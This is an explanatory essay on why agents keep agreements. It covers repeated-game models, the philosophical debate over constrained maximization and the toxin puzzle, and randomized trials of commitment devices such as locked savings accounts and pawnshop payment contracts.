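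In one model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and others then decide whether to trust them. A contribution normally benefits the group more than it burdens the contributor, but some people face a hardship that makes the burden greater than the benefit. Observers see who contributed but can't always tell why someone refused. Under a flexible norm, they still trust people who didn't contribute but seem to have faced hardship, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

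Suppose contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and the next person's trust raises it by 2. Under the rigid norm, refusing always loses that trust, so people without a hardship contribute if their discount factor is at least 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the norm is flexible and a false excuse succeeds 40 percent of the time, refusing loses the trust only 60 percent of the time, and the threshold rises to 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. People whose discount factors fall between the two thresholds are opportunists, who contribute under the rigid norm and make excuses under the flexible one.

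A drawback of the rigid norm is that very patient people contribute even when they face real hardship. With the numbers Lie-Panis and colleagues use, such a person gives up 2 to provide the group with 0.75.

Which norm can survive depends on the population. If most people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, people with an excuse usually deserve trust, so observers do better by trusting them and the rigid norm collapses. If people are less patient and excuses are easier to fake, only the rigid norm survives, and if people are extremely impatient, neither does. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect stricter rules among strangers than among friends, and less allowance for needs that are hard to verify. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy, whose needs are comparable but less visible, rarely do.

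These examples fit the theory, but they were familiar before anyone built the model, and Lie-Panis and colleagues present no new data. Societies might have rigid rules for other reasons, for instance because simple rules are easier to remember. The theory can explain why a rule has no exceptions, but the people in the model keep the rule to protect their reputations, so it doesn't explain why someone would keep it when nobody could ever find out.

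### Why victims may forgive

The grim trigger requires the victim to punish forever. After a breach, both fleets earn 1 a season when they could earn 3, so if the cheat suggests a fresh start, the victim gains by agreeing. But a fleet that expects to be forgiven has no reason to comply in the first place.

Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, raises this objection to theories that treat treaties as repeated games, because states can and often do renegotiate. Two parties can avoid the problem by using the merchants' rule. If the cheat has to stay out for a season while the victim fishes the ground, the victim earns 5 instead of 3 and so does not want to forgive early. Barrett explains that a treaty among three or more parties may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

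Suppose a full cut in pollution costs a state 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state that breaks the agreement must then make the full cut alone for a year. With three states, each earns 1 when they all cut, but the two punishers earn 2 each, so they prefer to punish. With four states, each earns 3 from cooperating but still only 2 from punishing, so the punishers would rather forgive. With ten states, each earns 15 from cooperating and still 2 from punishing.

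The ten states could make their threat believable by asking less of one another. If each normally made only 13 percent of the full cut, cooperation would be worth slightly less than 2, and they would be willing to punish. Under this rule, states can agree to deep cuts only if few of them take part. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. He later added that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes harsh penalties that states may not want to carry out.

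The result depends partly on who punishes. If only two of the ten states suspended their cuts, each would earn 16 that year instead of 15, so they would be willing to punish. The threat could then protect the full cut if the states were patient enough. But the seven other states that had complied would each lose 4 while the punishment lasted. Together they could easily afford to pay the two punishers to forgive, which brings back Barrett's problem.

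Barrett's 2008 paper compares the penalties in real treaties. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a state that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the state had to consent to its next limit, so it could hold out for a generous one and escape the penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, members threatened to ban trade in those chemicals with states that stayed out. They never had to impose the ban, but they had a reason to do so if needed, because it would stop production from moving to non-members.

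### Too many equilibria and no tomorrow

According to the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, almost any pattern of behavior can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough, can see everything that happens, and each earn more than they could guarantee themselves. In the fishing game, a fleet can guarantee itself 1 by always fishing. The fleets could both comply and earn 3 each, or take turns poaching and average about 2.5 each. Or one fleet could comply every season while the other poached every fourth season, averaging about 2.25 and 3.5 respectively.

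Both fleets could also poach forever. Friedman and Oprea, in *A Continuous Dilemma*, note that the theorem supports constant defection just as easily as cooperation. A discount factor above 0.5 therefore makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Poaching by a patient fleet is also consistent with the theory, so compliance by one is only weak evidence for it. Comparing agreements provides a better test, because they should fail more often when breaches take longer to notice or partners are more likely to leave.

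Every threat in these models also depends on the parties dealing with each other again. Suppose the fleets know that they will stop fishing after ten seasons. Nothing can deter a breach in the tenth season, so both will fish the ground then, whatever happens in the ninth. Nothing can deter a breach in the ninth either, then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Friedman and Oprea credit this point to Nash as well. The fleets can avoid the problem if they don't know which season will be the last.

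A breach can also end the relationship by putting the other party out of business. Suppose a season of poaching might earn the first fleet enough to drive out the second, after which the first would earn 5 every season. If this happens with probability *s*, and the second fleet otherwise retaliates forever, the first complies only if δ(1 − *s*) is at least 0.5. When *s* is 0.3, it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.71. When *s* is 0.5 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. If the breach is more likely than not to succeed, a more patient fleet is more tempted by it, because it puts more weight on the high earnings that would follow.

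The second fleet is safer if the first needs several seasons of poaching to ruin it. The response window is the time others have to detect and respond to a secret breach before it succeeds. If ruin takes five seasons and the poaching shows up in the catch figures after three, the second fleet has two seasons left to retaliate. If ruin takes only two, the second fleet will be out of business before the poaching shows up.

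## Whether a rational agent can keep a rule by resolve alone

The threat of retaliation can't protect an agreement in its last season, when there is no later season to retaliate in, and fines don't deter a breach that nobody will discover. Philosophers have long asked whether a rational agent who has already benefited from an agreement has any reason to keep it in such cases. Some think resolve is enough, because the agent has decided to comply and does not reopen the question. Others doubt that a rational agent could decide in advance to comply, or think it would be irrational to follow through.

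### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave these doubts to a character he called the Foole in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when it brings a man so much power that he no longer has to fear what others say or do. One example is an heir who kills his father to take the crown.

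Hobbes's reply covers only cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can enforce the covenant. He argues that nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenants, and so shows that he thinks it reasonable to break them, can join or stay in an alliance only if the others misjudge him, which he can't reasonably count on. If he gets away with it by luck, the choice was still unwise. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win either, and if he wins, he teaches others to rebel against him.

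This argument depends on the odds of discovery, so it is weaker against a Foole who keeps his opinions to himself. Suppose he gains 5 from a breach, his allies discover one breach in 100, and he would lose 100 if they excluded him from the alliance. His expected loss is only 1, so he can expect to gain from the breach.

### Constrained maximizers

David Gauthier accepted that people can face such cases. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. With the payoffs of the closed fishing ground, each earns 3 if they help each other and 1 if they harvest alone. A farmer who gets help and doesn't return it earns 5, and the other earns 0. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his neighbor has helped him, he can earn 3 by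 returning the help or 5 by leaving. The neighbor foresees that he will leave and doesn't help him, so each earns 1.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will bring the most from that point on. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's condition that a constrained maximizer cooperates only if her expected payoff, given the probability that the other person cooperates, is higher than what she would get if nobody cooperated. With the farmers' payoffs, if her partner cooperates with probability *x*, her expected payoff is 3*x*, so she cooperates if *x* is above one third.

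Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers do better because other people make agreements with them. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that constrained maximizers gain from having more opportunities to choose, not from the choices themselves. He also notes that a constrained maximizer will cooperate even in the last round of a repeated game if she expects her partner to be one too. Two such fleets could therefore leave their fishing ground closed for all ten seasons, even if both knew the tenth would be the last.

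### How well others must read a disposition

Whether an agent gains by being a constrained maximizer depends on how easily others can tell that she is one. Suppose strangers meet in pairs for a single deal, and a share *r* of them are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other with probability *p* and both cooperate; otherwise, neither cooperates. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she wrongly trusts him with probability *q*, and he exploits her. In all other cases, both earn 1.

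On average, a constrained maximizer earns 1 + 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*) and a straightforward one earns 1 + 4*qr*. The constrained maximizer therefore does better if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | How many times larger *p* must be than *q* |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 2% | 26.5 |

Suppose half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.2, constrained maximizers earn 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, constrained maximizers earn 1.6 and straightforward ones 1.8, so constraint is no longer the better strategy. If nobody can tell the two types apart, *p* equals *q* and constraint is never better. The more an agent can gain from breach, the better constrained maximizers must be at telling the types apart. If exploiting someone earned 41 instead of 5, *p* would have to be more than 20 times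 as large as *q* for constraint to be better.

Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. As Koons (1994) summarizes the argument, a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if she is one. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, observes that it would be better still to seem trustworthy without being so. In the example, a skilled liar who fooled constrained maximizers 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for other liars, would earn 1.8, while the constrained maximizers would earn 1.7. Gauthier's argument therefore works best for people who are bad at lying.

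It also requires enough other people to be constrained already. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constraint pays only if constrained people make up more than a fifth of the population. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that Gauthier's model fits one rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers. If both parties choose their dispositions rationally, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

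### The toxin puzzle

If the neighbor is a good judge of sincerity, the retiring farmer can get help only if he really intends to return it. A thought experiment in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) casts doubt on whether he can form that intention.

A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She is free to change her mind afterward and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

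The woman would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. Her first plan is to form the intention to drink the toxin, collect the money and then not drink. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. She then considers actually drinking it, but realizes that by the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether she gets the money. She will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

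Kavka doesn't allow the agent to get around the problem through methods such as hiring a hypnotist or using a commitment device, like a contract that would penalize her for not drinking. She can repeat "I will drink that toxin" until midnight, but repeating the words isn't the same as intending to drink. He concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. People can't form them at will, any more than they can believe something just because the belief would be useful.

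The farmer has the same problem. He gains from intending to help, but by the time he has to act, his neighbor has already helped him, and he can only lose by helping in return. If Kavka is right, a farmer who cares only about his earnings can't sincerely promise to help, and so can't be a constrained maximizer.

Gauthier replies that a rational person would drink the toxin. Suppose the billionaire would let her spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube that released the toxin into her mouth in the morning. Gauthier argues that this would be worth doing for a million dollars, so simply deciding to drink the toxin must be even better, because she would avoid the uncomfortable night. But she would have no choice in the morning if she were tied up. The example shows that it would be rational for her to make sure she drinks, which Kavka could accept, but not that it would be rational to drink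 if she were free not to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent philosophers who reject the view that ordinary people can't win the prize.

### Resolute choice and stable intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a broader problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve her well. One response, called sophisticated choice, is to predict one's later choices and adopt only plans that one will carry out. The farmer could pay someone 0.5 to hold a deposit that he would lose if he didn't return the help. He would then earn 2.5, which is better than 1, but he could have earned 3 by making the same plan and keeping to it without the deposit. McClennen makes this kind of criticism in his 1990 book, in the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*,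 where he considers a sophisticated chooser who pays an outsider for a service she could have provided herself for free.

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and later carries it out because it was her plan. According to Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the person must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, and she can because coordinating her choices over time saves resources that she values at both points. Piper therefore regards resolute choice as an exercise of reason, not willpower. McClennen denies that a resolute person acts against her preferences, because when she acts she prefers to carry out the plan, although she would prefer a different outcome if she considered the outcomes on their own.

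If the farmer prefers to return the help, the original payoffs no longer describe what he wants, and it isn't surprising that he helps. If he still prefers to leave, McClennen has to explain why he would stay. McClennen answers that it can be useful for preferences to depend on context, and he infers from this, as Gauthier does in his own argument, that it can be rational.

Michael Bratman takes a position between resolute and sophisticated choice. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he starts by observing that people settle partial plans in advance and fill in the details later, which helps them organize their lives and coordinate with others. Plans can't do this if people abandon them whenever another option looks better. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman finds resolute choice too rigid because it can prevent people from responding when they reassess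 their options. But sophisticated choice can't explain why someone should sometimes keep to an intention even though she now ranks another option higher.

On Bratman's solution, roughly, a person should keep to a plan if she will later be glad that she did and would regret having abandoned it. A captain who has decided to have only one drink may want a second at nine o'clock, but he should keep to his plan if he would regret the second drink at dawn. The woman who drinks the toxin will regret it, since the money was already hers. She should therefore abandon her intention to drink it, and because she can foresee this, she can't form that intention. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that future regret is the basis of a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle.

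By the same test, the farmer should leave for Florida. If he cares only about his earnings, he will later see the help he gave as work that brought him nothing. Stable intentions can help an agent keep a rule despite passing temptation, but not when the agent will never regret breaking it.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Even if the farmer can make himself trustworthy, it may not be rational for him to act on that disposition. Parfit's main objection to Gauthier is that a disposition may be beneficial to have, and rational to acquire, without being rational to act on.

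Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys him. To stay free, the other becomes someone who ignores all threats, and since the bomber can see this, further threats are pointless. But the bomber carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the other to become someone who ignores threats, but ignoring this one would get him killed when he could save himself by handing over a coconut.

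Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat. He later held that this would be rational only if the person still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the man's life and rescuers had just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, it would still be rational for the man to die for the coconut, because the past benefit was larger than the loss.

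Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it remains beneficial. That would handle the coconut case, but it would also release the farmer from his promise. Being trustworthy helped the farmer when he made the agreement, but once his neighbor has helped him, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break his promise and leave. The same is true of any promise that someone can break quickly and in secret.

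In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy likewise argues that a rational intention to drink the toxin would not make drinking it rational.

### Gauthier's reply

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier replies that this kind of objection relies on a mistaken comparison between actions and beliefs. A belief can be useful but false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. The objection requires a similarly independent standard for actions, by which the rational act is always the one with the best results from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, partly by allowing her to make sincere promises, and an act is rational if it comes from deliberating in that way.

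Gauthier adds that the standard view is self-defeating, because a rational person would sometimes have to make herself irrational to get what she wants. Parfit doesn't think this counts against the view. It already implies that people should become trustworthy if this would benefit them, and that the costly acts that follow are an unwelcome side effect. As Parfit also points out, Gauthier accepted that a demon could reward people for false beliefs about rationality. So even if people would benefit from accepting Gauthier's theory, that wouldn't make it true.

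According to Gauthier's 1994 theory, it is rational to keep a promise if doing so leaves a person better off than if she had made no commitment. The farmer should return the help, even though he could now earn 5 by refusing, because he still earns 3 instead of the 1 he would have earned alone. But someone who promises to meet a friend may break the promise if she then remembers that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, and the meeting matters little to either of them.

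This test creates a problem when the outcome depends on luck. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbor help each other, he has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0, an average of 6.4, so promising to return the help looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so he would break it. The neighbor gets 9 if she harvests alone, 10 if the farmer returns her help, and 0 if he doesn't. A promise he would keep only 80 percent of the time is worth 8 to her on average, so she refuses, and the farmer gets 5.

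Threats have a similar problem. Suppose two neighbors share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops contributing. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him with no usable lane, which is worse for him than making no threat and maintaining the lane alone. On Gauthier's test, he shouldn't carry it out, and because he knows this, he can't sincerely make the threat. This matters for agreements that depend on the victim punishing a breach even though doing so harms the victim too.

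Gauthier proposes judging a general policy instead of a single promise or threat. A firm may be right to retaliate against a price cut, even at a loss, if its policy of retaliating has made it better off overall. But this reasoning can't justify a threat whose failure would be catastrophic, because the agent would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy could ever gain. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and he now accepted that he had overlooked this limit.

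### What ideal rationality can guarantee

If Gauthier or McClennen is right, ideally rational agents could keep a mutually beneficial agreement without enforcement, as long as they could judge one another's intentions well enough. If Kavka and Parfit are right, ideally rational agents who care only about their own payoffs would break the agreement once they had received the benefit and could break it unseen. To comply, agents would need some other motive, such as conscience or concern for the other party. Kavka says that people who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises to themselves could use such a promise to help them win the million dollars.

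Parfit's view also allows that someone might become trustworthy because it benefits her and then be unable to stop easily. She might return her neighbor's help even if doing so were irrational, so her behavior alone couldn't show whether Parfit or Gauthier is right. The disagreement matters most for agents who can change their dispositions whenever they like. On Parfit's view, such an agent should be trustworthy while making an agreement and stop once the other side has done its part, whereas Gauthier thinks it should keep the agreement.

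Even Gauthier's argument fails if others can't judge an agent's intentions at all, because being trustworthy then brings no better offers. If nobody can detect the breach either, none of these theories gives a purely self-interested agent a reason to comply. Experiments can test how many people follow rules under such conditions.

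## Commitment devices and the trials that tested them

The retiring farmer's deposit, which he would lose if he didn't return his neighbor's help, is a commitment device. His neighbor only has to know how large it is and whether he can get it back, so she doesn't have to judge his character. There are several other kinds of commitment device.

### Ways to bind oneself

A fleet owner who has agreed to stay out of a fishing ground can remove an option by selling his gear. He can post a bond, money he loses if his boats enter the ground. He can delegate the decision by giving the harbor master the right to keep his boats in port. Or he can stake his reputation by telling every buyer that his fish never comes from that ground, so that buyers would stop buying from him if he broke the agreement.

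With the payoffs used earlier, a fleet gains at most 2 by breaking the agreement, so a bond of 2.5 makes it comply whatever the other fleet does. But if only one fleet posts a bond, the other still fishes and earns 5, while the bonded fleet earns nothing. The fleets do better if each posts a bond that it loses only by fishing while the other complies. As long as the other fleet complies, complying then earns 3 and fishing earns 2.5, and a fleet whose partner fishes can fish too without losing its bond. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to comply only if others verifiably do the same. It requires someone who can tell which fleet fished, and both fleets fishing is still an equilibrium.

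The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up options can be an advantage. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller has already made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, there is no sale.

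Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggested that the victim could give the kidnapper evidence of something disgraceful the victim had done, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked.

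Schelling later wrote about people who bind themselves against their own future choices. He described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor, for example, might address his to his licensing board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. Most trials of commitment devices have studied people who, like the patient, doubt themselves, rather than people who, like the victim, are doubted by someone else.

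### Governments that would later change course

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that governments can need commitment devices even if they have no trouble with temptation. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. But once people live there, protecting them is worth the money, so a government that always does what is best from that point on will build the defenses. People foresee this and build the houses. The government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the government will later prefer to abandon it even if nothing unexpected happens.

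Their best-known application is inflation. In a simplified version, a government gains when inflation is higher than people expected, because unemployment falls for a while, but inflation itself is harmful. Let *π* be inflation and *e* the inflation people expect, both in percent, and suppose the government's payoff is 4(*π* − *e*) − *π*². Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing 2 percent inflation. People know this and expect 2 percent, so there is no surprise and the payoff is −4. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the payoff would be 0. Just announcing zero inflation wouldn't be enough, because if people believed the announcement, the government could raise its payoff to 4 by choosing 2 percent.

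Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments delegate the choice of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. If the banker gives surprises a weight of 1 instead of 4, she chooses inflation of 0.5 percent, and the government's own payoff rises from −4 to −0.25. But she will also do less to support employment in a recession than the government would like.

### Who can undo the device

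Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a constitutional commitment device in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, delayed repayment and dismissed judges who opposed them, which made lenders reluctant. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges became harder to dismiss. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders now trusted the government to repay. England also needed to borrow more because it was fighting an expensive war with France.

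Parliament could refuse to repay just as a king could. North and Weingast answered this objection by arguing that a default now required the agreement of several bodies, and that people with an interest in repayment had influence in Parliament. David Stasavage argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that this influence mattered most. On his account, lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to them, were in power.

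People who build a commitment device can often dismantle it. An owner can buy new gear, and a legislature can repeal the law that binds it. The device is still useful if dismantling it takes long enough for others to respond, or if the person who could release the agent would lose by doing so. For example, if the second fleet gets to keep the first fleet's bond after a breach, it would lose money by forgiving the breach. But it would also gain by reporting a breach that never happened, so the fleets may prefer that the bond go to charity.

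### Everyone offered and those who accepted

Economists have offered commitment devices to randomly chosen people, an experiment that can't be run with countries and their constitutions. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to create a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction on withdrawals was the only difference. The contract allowed early withdrawals for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area.

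The researchers assigned 842 clients to receive the offer. The bank reached 710 of them, and 202 (28 percent) accepted. A year later, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the whole assigned group than in a control group. That difference was about 80 percent of what clients had saved at the bank beforehand.

The average of 411 pesos includes people who never opened an account. If the offer had no effect on them, the whole difference came from the 24 percent of the assigned group who did open one, and the average effect on them was 411 divided by 0.24, or about 1,715 pesos. The 411-peso figure is the better guide for a bank deciding whether to offer the account to similar clients. The 1,715-peso figure applies to people who chose to be bound, so it doesn't show what would happen if the bank locked everyone's savings.

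The estimate is imprecise. The gain over the control group was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the average gain over a third group, which marketers had only encouraged to save, was not significant. The offer did make clients more likely to increase their savings than people in either of the other groups. But half of the people who opened an account never made another deposit, and only 6 of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. Among clients who had chosen a date, 110 accounts reached it and the clients left their savings in 109 of them, so the people who used the lock evidently liked it.

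Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device, also in the Philippines. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. Those who passed got the money back, and the rest forfeited it to charity. Only 11 percent of smokers offered the contract signed up. The offer raised the chance of passing the test by 3 percentage points, which implies roughly 27 points for those who signed if it had no effect on the others. The effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake, so the contract seems to have helped some people quit for good. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

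### Savers who paid the penalty

About two thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test and lost their deposits (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). John studied this problem in her own trial, which recruited 913 people in low- and middle-income areas of the Philippines who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Marketers helped them make a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account. Half of the participants could then also open an account that required regular deposits. Each client chose a penalty of at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the savings goal. If a client fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the remaining money. Another quarter of the participants could instead open a locked account like the earlier one, and the last quarter were a control group.

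| Device | Accepted | Effect on everyone offered | Estimated effect on takers | Takers who followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account, Ashraf and colleagues | 28% | 411 pesos after 12 months | 1,715 pesos | 50% made another deposit |
| Smoking deposit, Giné and colleagues | 11% | 3 points after 6 months | about 27 points | 34% passed the test |
| Regular deposits, John | 27% | 429 pesos after about 4 months | 1,392 pesos | 45% completed the plan |
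| Locked account, John | 42% | 148 pesos after about 4 months | 303 pesos | 21% made another deposit |

A commitment to make regular deposits raised savings almost three times as much as the lock did, but 55 percent of the clients who agreed to it broke the contract and paid a penalty. Most lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The commitment raised average savings but left the typical client who accepted it worse off, which a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed.

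John shows that bad luck can't easily explain the timing of the defaults, though it could explain some of them. Participants reported illnesses, lost jobs and other emergencies at a rate of about 3 percent a week. If these had caused the defaults, about 3 of the 114 clients would have stopped after the opening deposit, but 35 did.

She thinks many clients chose penalties that were too small because they overestimated their own patience. Suppose a client plans to give up 100 next week for a later benefit worth 130. When next week comes, she will give future benefits only half their value, so saving will feel like paying 100 for 65, and only a penalty above 35 will make her save. But if she expects to give future benefits 70 percent of their value, she thinks saving will feel like paying 100 for 91 and that a penalty of 10 will be enough. She chooses 10, fails to save and loses the 10, which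 leaves her worse off than if she had not used the device.

Someone who knows herself perfectly would choose a penalty just above 35, or refuse the contract if an emergency was too likely to force her to pay it anyway. In the trial, 80 percent of clients chose the smallest penalty allowed. Among people who showed more impatience about the present than about the future, those who reported strong temptation were less likely to sign up, which also fits this explanation.

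Larger stakes can work when people set themselves modest goals. In her review of earlier trials, John cites data-entry workers who could choose contracts that halved their daily pay if they missed a target they had set themselves. They chose such contracts 36 percent of the time and met the target in 97 percent of those cases.

### Whether people know what they need

If people choose commitment devices because they understand their own weaknesses, demand should be highest among those who need help and know it. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed impatience about the present but patience about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, though the effect for men was small and not significant. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014) found the opposite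 pattern among people ordering groceries for home delivery. About half committed to the food they had chosen in advance, and those who changed their minds the most were less likely to commit.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested demand for commitment among 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never pay more, so its only apparent attraction was the incentive to exercise, and 49 percent chose it. When the researchers assigned it to members at random, it raised attendance by about 3.5 visits.

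The researchers also offered members a contract that paid $80 if they visited the gym fewer than a certain number of times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the number, even though few people join a gym hoping to go less often. In a later version, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. They checked whether confusion between the two kinds of contract or inattention explained the result, and concluded that neither did. Many people seem to misjudge what such a contract is worth to them.

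Telling members about their past attendance, and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, reduced demand for the contracts to go more often, which suggests that much of the demand came from overconfidence. Carrera and colleagues also used a model of how members value exercise to estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each on average. Some missed the target and lost the $80, and others crowded their visits into the final days. They calculate that paying every member a small amount per visit would have raised attendance as much and done more good. That estimate depends on their model, but the choice of contradictory contracts doesn't, and that choice is hard to explain if everyone who accepts a commitment device wants to be bound.

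### Requiring a device and loosening it

People who refuse a commitment device may need it as much as those who accept it. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, tested this at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City in 2012. Borrowers left gold jewelry as security for three-month loans, which the usual contract let them repay at any time before the deadline. On average, borrowers put their chance of getting the jewelry back at 92 percent, but 44 percent of those under the usual contract lost it. The researchers designed a contract with three monthly payments and a late fee of 2 percent of the payment due. Depending on the day, a branch offered only the usual contract, only the new one, or a choice between them.

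When borrowers had to use the new contract, their average financial cost fell by 183 pesos, or 19 percent, and the default rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. When they could choose, only 11 percent took it, and average costs fell by just 12 pesos, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference of 171 pesos comes from the 89 percent who would have refused, because the others used the new contract in both cases. Dividing it by 0.89 gives an average saving of 192 pesos for people who didn't want the contract. Making the contract optional therefore missed most of the people it could have helped. The pawnshop had little reason to offer the contract, which cut its profits by an estimated 12 to 19 percent per borrower.

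The trial also tested promises without penalties. Some borrowers had to sign a statement that they would make the same monthly payments and that failing to pay on time would mean breaking their word. Their average cost fell by only 18 pesos. This is weak evidence that promises do nothing, because the data are also consistent with a saving of 142 pesos or an extra cost of 106. When the promise was optional, 33 percent made it, three times as many as chose the contract with late fees.

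A looser commitment device can achieve more than a stricter one if people are willing to put more into it. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) randomly assigned 136 Ugandan primary schools to a control group or to one of two savings programs for pupils. In one program, pupils could spend their savings only on school supplies and services. In the other, they received their savings in cash at a school market and could spend the money on anything. Pupils saved more in the cash program. When the researchers also held workshops for parents, families in that program bought more supplies and test scores rose by a modest 0.10 standard deviations. The stricter program did not improve scores. However, Karlan and Linden also cite American trials in which stricter accounts attracted more savings.

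A device can also lock in a bad choice. Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, asked people in Peru due to have a blood test whether they wanted to fix their choice of snack a day ahead. About two thirds did. The researchers then made some of them choose again on the spot. People who had committed to a healthy snack became less likely to choose one, while people who had committed to an unhealthy snack became more likely to choose a healthy one.

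People may accept a device more readily if they can stake something they already receive. The households in *Healthier by Precommitment* already received a 25 percent discount on healthy groceries. They could agree to lose it in any month when they failed to raise the healthy share of their shopping by 5 percentage points. Thirty-six percent agreed, and they raised their healthy share by an average of 3.5 points. The stake therefore changed what they bought, but the typical household probably missed the target in some months.

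### From people to organizations

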